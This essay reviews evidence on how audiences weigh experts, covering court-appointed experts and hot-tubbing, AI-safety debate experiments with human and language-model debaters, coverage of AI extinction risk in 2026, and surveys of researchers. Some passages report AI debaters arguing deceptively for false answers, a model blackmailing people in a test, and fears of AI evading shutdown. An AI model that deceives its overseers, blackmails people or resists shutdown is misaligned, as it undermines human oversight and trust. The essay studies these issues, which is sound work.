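If jurors distrust experts because each side has hired one, the court could appoint its own. Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991), in *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, tested this with 686 registered voters, who watched a video of a re-enacted rape trial. Of these, 540 deliberated and 146 were alternates who did not. The researchers varied whether the expert discussed psychological reactions to rape or a lie-detector test, testified for one side or for the court, and gave a one-sided or balanced account. A separate group saw no expert.

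In the experiment, jurors gave a court-appointed expert no more weight than an expert called by one side. They considered the trial no less fair and the judge no less competent when the court appointed the expert. But jurors who deliberated responded less to what the court's expert said, possibly because jurors have more motive to examine an argument when experts conflict, and less to discuss when the expert is neutral. The experiment did not establish this explanation, but broadcasters still have reason not to assume that a neutral specialist in the studio will settle a dispute between two guests.

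American judges seldom appoint experts. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, lists several reasons, including respect for the adversarial system, difficulty finding someone suitable and problems arranging payment. Judges may also realise too late that they need help.

### Experts who testify together

In *concurrent evidence*, often called "hot-tubbing", both sides' experts testify in the same session. In the English version, they take the oath together and the judge leads them through an agenda, one topic at a time. The Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and ‘Hot-Tubbing’ in English Litigation since the ‘Jackson Reforms’* (2016) recommends that judges put equivalent questions to each expert and alternate who answers first. The judge may let the experts question each other, and lawyers can then ask questions to fill any gaps. Two experienced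 judges warned against opening statements, which can make experts sound like advocates.

People who have used the method tend to like it. In the council's survey, 83% of judges, 84% of lawyers and 60% of experts thought it improved the quality of expert evidence. All the judges said it helped them decide disputed points. In one family case, the judge heard evidence in four hours that he would have expected to take two days.

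These figures call for caution because the lawyers' percentages imply that only about 32 lawyers answered, and the judges' are consistent with as few as six. The answers are also impressions, which cannot show whether the decisions were correct more often. Experts split almost evenly on whether the method made their evidence more neutral. One warned about pairing "a shrinking violet" with someone outspoken, and some lawyers thought judges found it harder to spot a coached expert than in ordinary cross-examination.

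Judges also have far more practice than jurors at weighing evidence. Australia, where the method is common, does not use it in jury trials, according to the Civil Jury Project (2016) at New York University. The evidence on jurors therefore comes from mock trials and is mixed.

In one study, members of the public watched an hour-long robbery trial in which the defendant pleaded insanity. When the experts testified separately, jurors tended to agree with the one who had better credentials, however strong the evidence was. When the experts testified together, credentials made no difference, according to the project report on Grantome, a database of research grants. *Mental state at time of offense in the hot tub* (Krauss, Gongola and colleagues, 2018) found that having experts testify together changed neither the verdicts nor the understanding of 150 people called for jury duty. Their existing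 attitudes to the insanity defence mattered more.

The two results are compatible. If better credentials favour the prosecution in some cases and the defence in others, jurors could stop relying on them without changing the overall conviction rate. But the second experiment provides no evidence that jurors will understand technical evidence better simply because the experts are talking to each other.

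Testifying together does not seem to make experts less partisan. Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) had clinicians and doctoral students assess a defendant's mental state for the prosecution, the defence or the court. Prosecution experts rated the defendant 1.87 standard deviations more responsible than defence experts did. Working on a joint report and testifying together made almost no difference. An earlier report on the project found that court-appointed experts were less biased, but this evidence is weak because only 48 of the 93 participants reached the testimony stage.

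### From the courtroom to the stage

Trials and debates both give audiences an unrepresentative sample of experts. As *Scientists as Experts Serving the Court* explains, a lawyer who dislikes one expert's opinion can call another, and the jurors usually never learn about the first. A debate team can likewise choose its most persuasive speaker.

General scepticism may also have a different effect outside court. Jurors have to reach a verdict if they can, and if they remain in doubt, the side with the burden of proof should lose. A debate audience has no such rule, so someone who leaves a debate on AI extinction risk trusting neither speaker may return to their earlier opinion, or conclude that nobody knows enough to justify acting. The second response favours people who want policy to stay as it is, regardless of which speaker had the better evidence.

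Jurors have several advantages over television viewers. They cannot switch off the trial, they may hear days of detail, and they must discuss it before deciding. In Salerno and colleagues' experiment, jurors began to distinguish between the two experts during that discussion. Television viewers usually hear a few minutes of argument and may never discuss it with anyone who noticed a flaw. So a safeguard that fails with attentive jurors will probably fail with television viewers too, and even one that works in court may not work for them.

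Mock jurors, however, cannot look up a claim or read what other specialists think, as a real audience can. Many judge a short transcript of a case with no real consequences. Some experiments also use unrealistic questioning. *The Impact of Rape Myth Education on Jury Decision-Making*, a 2024 review, urges caution about a finding that cross-examination reversed an expert's effect, partly because the questions went beyond what a real court would allow and the participants did not deliberate.

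Concurrent evidence would be fairly easy to adapt for a broadcast or a stage. The STEPS Centre, a British research centre, notes that public hearings and inquiries already use it. Before an event, the organisers could ask both guests to write down what they agree on. The moderator could read that out, skip the opening speeches and put the same questions to both guests, alternating who answers first. This would at least stop the guests from spending time on points neither disputes, but the moderator would need to know the subject well enough to set the agenda.

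Mock trials can show whether jurors prefer the better-designed study, but a well-designed study can still reach a false conclusion. Laboratory debates on questions with known answers can show whether audiences choose the correct answer.

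## Two debaters or one adviser: experiments on questions with known answers

In these experiments, a lay person chooses between two answers to a question, only one of which is true. Before choosing, some participants hear two debaters argue for opposite answers, while others question one expert adviser.

The adviser argues for the true answer in about half of the sessions and for the false one in the rest. Most real experts are right more often than that, but this even split makes the comparison with debate fair, because every debate has one speaker arguing for each answer. If advisers were nearly always right, people could score well just by agreeing with them, and the experiment would not show whether people could recognise a false argument.

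AI safety researchers designed these experiments to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems should argue in front of a human judge, who would reward the more convincing one. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, as Michael and colleagues explain. Organisers of public debates rely on much the same assumption. Some experiments used language models as debaters, but unless stated otherwise, the results below come from human judges, the lay people who chose an answer.

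### The first results, from short stories

The earliest experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 online workers had 90 seconds to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. Some saw only the story, some also saw quotations that hired writers had picked to support each answer, and some saw the quotations and a short argument for each answer. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. In a later survey, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments.

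Neither argument responded to the other, so the researchers next added a round of rebuttals. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used 16 of the best judges from a trial run and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. When judges saw the arguments and rebuttals, they chose the right answer 72.2% of the time and the wrong one 20.7% of the time, and otherwise declined to answer. When they saw only the quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. These differences could easily be due to chance. A heavier penalty for wrong answers made judges decline more often, but the arguments still did not help them.

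A year later, Michael and colleagues got a better result for debate. Their 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debating team, acted as both debaters and judges. Debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted, which the software highlighted as genuine. After each round the judge could ask questions or end the session. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 single-adviser sessions.

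Advisers who argued for the false answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. About half of the advisers argued for the true answer, so the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges were right about 88% of the time in those cases. Judges who heard one adviser therefore did slightly better than the debate audience when the adviser was right, and far worse when the adviser was wrong.

The judges also reported how sure they were. A judge who gave the true answer a probability of *p* and had asked for *t* further rounds scored

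$$\log_2 p - 0.05t$$

Someone who answered "50%" at the start, without hearing anybody, would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 after a debate and −1.24 after a single-adviser session. The penalty for extra rounds explains most of the adviser sessions' shortfall, but even without it those judges would have scored about −1, despite being right 74% of the time, because confident wrong answers lower the score sharply. A judge who was 95% sure of the false answer scored about −4.3.

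### Why an opponent helped

Michael and colleagues read the sessions in which judges chose the wrong answer. In 52% of the mistakes made with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of an adviser who was hiding it. In a debate, the opponent knows that evidence and has a motive to present it.

Judges learned some ways to question a lone adviser. They asked for evidence against the other answer, asked to see more of the text around a quotation, or described how the other answer might be true and watched how the adviser responded. But advisers learned too, and one arguing for the false answer could say that the story contained no evidence for the other answer, or act helpful to seem trustworthy. An interviewer who has not studied the subject is in a similar position, and cannot ask about evidence that the guest never mentions.

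Debates failed for different reasons. In 46% of the mistakes, the debater on the true side had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence. In 25%, the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other. Both problems also occur in broadcasting, where the better-informed guest may be badly prepared and the programme may run out of time before anyone can reply.

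*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports a similar advantage for debate when language models are the debaters and advisers. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a session with a single adviser. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

The experiment also compared judges who could ask questions during a debate with judges who only read a finished transcript. Both groups were equally accurate. This surprised the researchers, since questions let judges steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. If the same is true of public debates, taking questions from the floor may please an audience without helping it judge who is right.

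### Why the earlier experiments found nothing

The 2022 experiments compared showing people arguments with showing them none, while the later ones compared a debate with an adviser who might be lying. The findings do not contradict each other, because a debate can be better than an unreliable adviser and still be no better than reading the evidence oneself.

The judges in 2022 could also look at the story. In the two-round experiment, they answered about three quarters of the questions correctly without any arguments, which left less room for improvement. The later judges had to rely on what the speakers told them, without seeing the story. Their position was closer to that of a television viewer who hears two scientists disagree about a paper the viewer has not read.

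The writers in 2022 knew the exchange would end after one or two rounds. In Michael and colleagues' debates, only the judge could end the session, so either speaker might have to defend a claim again. That may have discouraged weak or dishonest arguments, though no experiment has isolated this effect.

The quotations probably mattered more than any of this. They were the only thing that helped judges in the one-round experiment. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* tested a language model as the judge, first without the quotations and then without the arguments. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, because a debater arguing for the false answer could then invent a version of the story that the judge couldn't check. Public debates usually resemble the version without quotations, since speakers cite studies from memory and nobody confirms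 on the spot that a study exists or supports the claim.

Michael and colleagues' advisers quoted more of the story per round than the debaters did, and their sessions lasted longer, averaging 4.0 rounds compared with 2.7. Judges therefore saw more of the text with an adviser but made more mistakes, presumably because one person arguing for a single answer had chosen every quotation.

### Claims about COVID-19

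Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when people already have opinions on the subject. They surveyed 650 people and selected 68, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical masks. Someone with mainstream views might accept that masks work in general without knowing whether this claim is true.

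GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, supplied the arguments in both formats and could cite research. Each session took about 11 minutes and had three rounds in which the participant could ask questions. There were 448 debates and 448 single-adviser sessions. Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after each session.

| Correct answers, before → after | Debate | One adviser |
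|---|---|---|
| All participants | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points among both people with mainstream views and people with sceptical views. A single adviser made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptical group somewhat more accurate. Accuracy was therefore 15 points higher with debate than with a single adviser in the mainstream group, and about 5 points higher in the sceptical group, where the difference could be due to chance.

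The losses in the mainstream group came from advisers who argued for the false answer. In 76 sessions, someone with mainstream views started with the right answer and then met such an adviser. They still had the right answer at the end in 39.5% of these sessions, compared with 60.9% of the equivalent sessions with sceptics. When Rahman and colleagues tested whether the benefit of debate differed between the two groups, the result was not statistically significant, so the difference may not be real. If it is, the reason may be that people who generally trust medical authorities are also more willing to trust an adviser who cites medical papers.

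Participants' confidence ratings were also more accurate after debates, with a Brier score of 0.231, compared with 0.335 after single-adviser sessions (lower is better). Answering "50%" to every question would give a score of 0.25, so participants did only slightly better than this after debates and worse after hearing a single adviser. They were overconfident after both formats, especially when they said they were more than 80% sure.

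These results are less precise than if a different person had judged each of the 896 sessions, because only 68 people took part and each judged many claims. One unusually gullible or well-informed person would have influenced several results. But debate's advantage of about 10 points over a single adviser is almost the same as with the short stories.

### Confidence without accuracy

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test in which each person judged only one question. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One pair of statements was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States had banned them, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government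 had paid for exploratory research and then decided that such flights were not viable.

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, argued both sides. The debater for the true statement pointed out that Concorde had started carrying passengers in 1976. The opponent replied that nobody can ban something that has no working version. The principle is sound, but the opponent applied it to a false premise, and a reader who had never heard of Concorde could not tell which debater was inventing the history.

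| | Debate (92 people) | One adviser (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence before (0–100) | 58.2 | 57.4 |
| Average confidence after (0–100) | 67.9 | 73.4 |
| Switched from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4.3% | 22.5% |

The single adviser raised confidence by 16 points but did not improve accuracy. People also switched answers more often after hearing the single adviser (42.5%) than after a debate (25%), but switches toward the correct answer and away from it cancelled out. If the researchers had measured only how many people switched answers or how confident they felt, they would have concluded that the single adviser worked better.

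The two groups differed in accuracy at the start, which makes debate look somewhat better than it was. The debate group began below 50%, so random switching would have improved its accuracy. If a quarter of the group had changed their answers regardless of whether they were right, the share of correct answers would have risen by about 4 points. It actually rose by 16 points, and random switching at that rate doesn't explain most of that increase.

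After the debate, 57.6% of people were right, with a margin of error of about 10 points. This is compatible with guessing, and the final 9-point gap between the two formats could also be due to chance. The direction of the switches is stronger evidence, since nineteen people in the debate group moved to the true answer and four moved away from it.

Debate substantially improved the answers of people who were badly misinformed to begin with, but most of them still ended with the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues first asked a question about the general topic, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Among the 45 people in the debate group who got this general question wrong, the share who chose the true specific statement rose from 20% to 44%.

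Discussing a debate afterwards also raised confidence. In another part of the study, 127 people read a debate, gave an answer and then discussed it in small online groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. Deliberation did help mock jurors, but they had longer to talk, and lawyers had already pointed out the flaws in the evidence. When people share the same limited information, a few minutes of conversation may make them more confident without making them more accurate.

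Confident members of a debate audience are still more likely to be right than hesitant ones, but they are often overconfident. When Carro and colleagues pooled the debate group with the people who went on to discuss their answers, 61% of the judgements made straight after the debate were right, rising to 75% among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* found that accuracy rose more steeply with confidence, and judges who were at least 75% sure after a debate were right 94% of the time. But in Michael and colleagues' debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

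### When the better speaker is wrong

In all of these comparisons, the researchers tried to pair debaters of similar skill. Michael and colleagues drew theirs from the same small pool, and the other teams usually had a language model argue against a copy of itself. Public debaters are rarely so evenly matched. A specialist may know far more than the opponent but be a much worse speaker.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found in an experiment with 369 people that a style of argument unrelated to the truth moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, hearing a debate improved accuracy by 6.9 points. The figures come from different subjects and are not strictly comparable, but their similar size suggests that a stylistic advantage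 for the wrong side could cancel most or all of the accuracy an audience gains from a debate.

Persuasive skill is less of a problem when both sides have it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs*, the researchers made speakers more persuasive by having each generate up to 32 versions of an argument and use the most convincing. With language models as judges, accuracy rose as both debaters became more persuasive, but fell as a single adviser became more persuasive. In debates, the added skill helped the side defending the correct answer more than the side defending the wrong one. An adviser defending the wrong answer had no opponent to point out the flaws in a more convincing false argument.

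Michael and colleagues saw a similar pattern among human judges when they compared human speakers with GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. Accuracy after debates was 78% with GPT-4 and 84% with people. After single-adviser sessions, it was 80% with GPT-4 and 74% with people. Judges advised by GPT-4 were right 87% of the time when it argued for the false answer but only 74% of the time when it argued for the true one, perhaps because catching it in an obvious lie settled the matter. The differences between the human and AI speakers were too small to rule out chance, but both experiments suggest that a highly persuasive speaker reduces judges' accuracy most when no opponent is there to respond.

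All the arguments were also in writing. Judges could reread a claim, and most could see the whole exchange before deciding. They could not hear a confident voice, watch one speaker interrupt another or notice the rest of the audience laughing. Style has more ways to influence a live audience, which is also less able to check one argument against another.

### How reliable must a single adviser be?

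An organiser who invites one speaker normally hopes that this person is right far more than half the time. A simple calculation using published figures from Rahman and colleagues gives a rough idea of how reliable the speaker must be to serve an audience better than a debate would. They did not make this calculation themselves.

| Adviser argued for | Participant's first answer | Sessions | Right at the end |
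|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| The true answer | Wrong | 83 | 74.7% |
| The false answer | Right | 140 | 49.3% |
| The false answer | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

Advisers had some advantage when they were right, even without a debate. Those arguing for the right answer won over about three quarters of the people who started out wrong, while those arguing for the wrong answer won over about half of the people who started out right. With the rows combined, participants finished with the right answer in 83.9% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37.4% when the adviser was wrong.

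If the adviser is right with probability *q*, the expected share of correct answers is

$$0.839q + 0.374(1-q)$$

A debate produced 70.1%. One adviser therefore does better only when

$$q > \frac{0.701 - 0.374}{0.839 - 0.374} \approx 0.70$$

So the adviser has to be right more than about 70% of the time for participants to be more accurate than they are after a debate. The threshold is about 74% for participants with mainstream views, whom false advice misled more often, and 63% for sceptics. In Michael and colleagues' experiment with short stories, participants were right 84% of the time after a debate, 88% after hearing an adviser who was right and 60% after hearing one who was wrong. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 86%.

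The calculation assumes that people would treat a reliable adviser the same way they treated one who was right half the time. They would probably trust an adviser with a good record more, which helps when the adviser is right and hurts when the adviser is wrong, but this makes little difference to the threshold. If everyone believed the adviser, the audience would be right exactly as often as the adviser was, and the threshold would equal the accuracy of the debate, which is 70% for the COVID-19 claims and 84% for the stories.

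It also assumes evenly matched debaters. If the debater on the false side is much more skilled, a debate becomes less accurate and the threshold falls. It counts only right answers and leaves out the extra overconfidence that single advisers produced, so an organiser who also cares about calibration should demand a more reliable adviser.

The thresholds are also imprecise. The margin of error for the COVID-19 claims is roughly 12 points either way, even if one treats every session as independent. The figure for the stories is much less certain because it comes from only 96 single-adviser sessions.

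Nobody can look up how often a particular expert will be right about a disputed question, but the chance that a randomly chosen expert is right equals the share of experts who hold the correct view. Suppose that 97% of experts agree on a yes-or-no question and the majority is correct. With the COVID-19 figures, an audience would be right about 82% of the time after hearing one randomly chosen expert, compared with 70% after a debate. If the experts split 60 to 40 and the majority is correct, the figure for one expert falls to about 65%, so the debate is better. If they split evenly, the figure for one expert is about 61%, whichever side is right.

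This supports letting a climate scientist explain the causes of global warming without an opponent. It also supports adding a second speaker when a field is divided, as it is over AI extinction risk, although opinion there does not split simply into yes and no. A weight-of-evidence statement might make a debate more accurate in either case, but none of these experiments tested one.

However, organisers tend to invite people who are well known, available and good at talking, rather than choosing speakers at random. None of those qualities makes an expert more likely to be right, and when a speaker is wrong, the lack of an opponent does more harm if the speaker is good at talking.

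## What counts as balance on AI extinction risk: the 2026 dispute over coverage

Adding a second speaker gives a fair picture only if the two together represent the field reasonably well. In 2026, critics accused film-makers and broadcasters of choosing unrepresentative speakers on AI extinction risk, but they disagreed about which side had received too much attention. Some likened the people who warn of extinction to climate deniers, while others said the same of the people who dismiss the warnings.

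### A documentary and a resignation

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in cinemas on 27 March 2026. Its co-director Daniel Roher, an expectant father, asks interviewees what AI will do to the world. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects it to kill everyone; critics of the industry's present conduct, such as the linguist Emily Bender; optimists, such as the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis; and the heads of three leading AI companies.

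A much larger wave of coverage began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces posts in which he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. His resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

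Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), supported him. Common Dreams reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, but also said that "the risk from present models is low". Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, another well-known safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

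### The opposing complaints

In Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt accuses the documentary of false balance. She objects to its placing Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, beside Yudkowsky, whom she describes as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. She also complains that the film puts the most frightening predictions first and omits Yudkowsky's proposal that governments be willing to bomb rogue data centres.

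Comparing credentials does not establish false balance. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured scientists in the field, also warn that AI could endanger civilisation, so Yudkowsky's lack of academic standing does not show that experts reject his concern. That lack of standing is a better argument for choosing a different guest. Few of those who share the concern are as certain of disaster as he is.

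Weiss-Blatt is more convincing about factual claims that Roher did not challenge. One guest says that an Anthropic model learned to blackmail people "on its own". She replies that the researchers had tried hundreds of prompts and put heavy pressure on the model to get this result. Both can be true, since the researchers could have built a situation that encouraged blackmail without teaching it to the model, but viewers needed to know about the set-up.

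Another guest says that selling a sandwich involves more regulation than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt calls this false because consumer, employment and competition laws already apply to AI. This correction is weaker because many of those laws also apply to sandwich shops, and the guest may have meant rules written specifically for the product. Weiss-Blatt also disputes a claim about data centres and drinking water by the journalist Karen Hao, who criticises the industry's present conduct. Roher's gentle interviewing therefore helped speakers with different views, and removing the people who warn of extinction would not have fixed that problem.

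Critics of the September coverage complained that broadcasters presented no opposing view. The science writer Philip Ball makes this case in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. On 9 September, Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, answered, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks journalists assumed that the people who build the technology must know best. He argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the industry makes them less reliable.

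*Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) accuses the press of telling people that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. From the political right, Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026) criticises NBC for opening its morning programme with "Doomsday warning!" *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026) makes a similar complaint but praises CBS for letting viewers decide for themselves.

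The Fox News column also quotes ABC anchor David Muir, whose sentence shows how a warning can change as journalists repeat it. Muir attributed the "greater than 10% chance" to "a former AI researcher", but the figure came from Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic. In the quoted sentence, Muir also left out Hubinger's remark about present models.

The newsletter Decoding Fox News (2026) makes the opposite complaint after summarising 20 hours of Fox News output. It says the channel defended the AI industry while experts were pleading for more regulation. President Trump had called the warnings a "hoax".

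These complaints can all be right, because they concern different programmes. NBC could have been too credulous and Fox News too dismissive in the same week. But the critics mostly chose examples that supported their case, and none of these articles includes a count of coverage like the one Boykoff and Boykoff made for climate change, so they cannot show which failing was more common.

Other critics think adding an opponent would not fix the coverage. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and military AI. Zeteo tried to be fair by publishing an essay from each side. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book with Yudkowsky, argued that the threat was real. Marx (2026) replied in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that such stories impress investors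 and that the companies' environmental damage is the greater threat. Readers could accept both of Marx's claims without learning how likely extinction is.

### How AI researchers answered in 2023

Whether any of this coverage was unbalanced depends partly on what experts think. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 1,321 who estimated how likely advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Reports that present these figures as the chance of extinction alone overstate the researchers' estimates, because the question also covered outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future.

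The rest of the sample received one of two similar questions at random. One asked about the next hundred years and also had a median of 5%. The other asked about humans failing to control advanced AI and had a median of 10%. Failing to control AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so its probability should not exceed the overall probability of an AI catastrophe. Different people answered each question, so no one contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently changed the typical answer by as much as a factor of two.

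About 15% of the 20,000 researchers invited took part. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, explains how the organisation tried to avoid attracting mainly worried people. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents were paid. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about it little or very little, the median estimate was still 5%.

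This is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the result. But if people who had barely considered the question gave the same typical answer as everyone else, "5%" may partly be what people write when they think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out. AI Impacts itself advises treating the answers as rough estimates.

Scientific American worries instead about the influence of effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat comparable to nuclear weapons. AI Impacts replies that such research is easy to fund and that much of the money went on paying respondents to reduce bias. AI Impacts' checks defend its work better than its motives do, but no check can show how the 85% who did not respond would have answered.

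### Why the median and the mean tell different stories

The median is the middle answer when researchers line up from the lowest estimate to the highest. The mean adds up all the estimates and divides by the number of people, so a few very high answers can raise it a lot. Suppose there are ten researchers. Four say 1%, two say 5%, two say 10% and two say 64%. The median is 5%, while the mean is

$$\frac{4(1)+2(5)+2(10)+2(64)}{10} = 16.2\%$$

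These invented answers match both published figures, but the real answers had a different pattern. In the real survey, at least half of the researchers gave 5% or less, so the higher half must have averaged at least 2 × 16.2 − 5 = 27.4%.

A journalist can truthfully report that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5%, or that researchers put it at 16% on average. The 5% figure hides the researchers who are very worried, while the 16% figure makes their view sound typical. The share of researchers who put the risk above a given level is often more informative than either. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

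Giving two sides equal time can also mislead viewers by exaggerating the risk that researchers see. If a producer invites one guest from each end of the invented group, one will say 64% and the other 1%. A viewer who splits the difference will arrive at about 32%, which is twice the mean and six times the median. If the guests said 10% and 0% instead, the midpoint would be exactly the median.

Some researchers object to expressing extinction risk as a single percentage. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die with a star on one side and three sides that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. Somebody could report the lower figure, which counts only the star they know about, or the higher one, which assumes that all three unseen sides also have stars. For the same reason,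 two researchers could give very different estimates of extinction risk even if they agree about the evidence.

### What newer surveys add

AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, but newer surveys mostly ask about other things. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 language models the 2023 question, but still used the 2023 answers to represent human researchers. The models' answers can't replace a new survey of researchers, because the models learned from what people had already written.

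*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 study of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's responses. The experts thought that if governments and companies carried on as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But the study's definition of a catastrophe included a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. A journalist who placed this result next to Hubinger's 10% would be comparing human extinction with events that could be as limited as a bad financial crisis.

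Other surveys asked how fast AI should develop. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in 2025 about four in ten researchers opposed developing it as quickly as possible and 29% favoured doing so. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half wanted to slow or stop the most advanced work. The samples and questions differ, so the figures do not show a trend. Someone can also want to slow AI because of unemployment or misinformation without expecting extinction.

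*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warns that AI could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of AI development. The signatures show that concern extends well beyond Coxon, but they don't show what share of employees agree, because nobody records who chose not to sign.

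### Why the experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) questioned 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students to find out what lies behind estimates of P(doom), slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Their beliefs fell into two loose groups. People who expected AI to remain a controllable tool tended to think that humans could switch off a misbehaving system and that others overstated the risk. Those who saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

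| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% |
| Human-level or better AI is too far away to worry about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% |

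The first and third shares add up to 120%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the sample thought both that the risks deserved concern and that people exaggerated them. A debate between two camps doesn't represent these people. The beliefs within each group were also loosely connected. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

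The least concerned participants also knew the least about AI safety research. Across the whole sample, 63% had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that explaining basic concepts would improve communication.

That might help, but the survey does not show that learning the concepts makes people worried. People who already worry about the danger have more reason to study it than people who find it implausible. Only about ten participants were safety researchers, most of them from the same fellowship programme as Field, and only 10% of those invited replied. AI Impacts' larger survey is also evidence against such an effect, since people who had thought little about the subject gave the usual 5%.

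### Two months of structured argument

If ignorance of the other side's case caused the disagreement, a long and careful exchange should reduce it. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute found large differences between specialists and generalists with good forecasting records. In April and May 2023, it ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

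Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people in two groups, one concerned about AI risk and one sceptical. The concerned group, made up of specialists, put the chance that AI would end or permanently cripple humanity by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mainly "superforecasters" who had done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments, put it at 0.12%.

Participants looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the researchers calculated that resolving even one of the top cruxes would probably narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Neither group moved substantially towards the other during the project. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025),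 presents this as a limit of adversarial collaboration.

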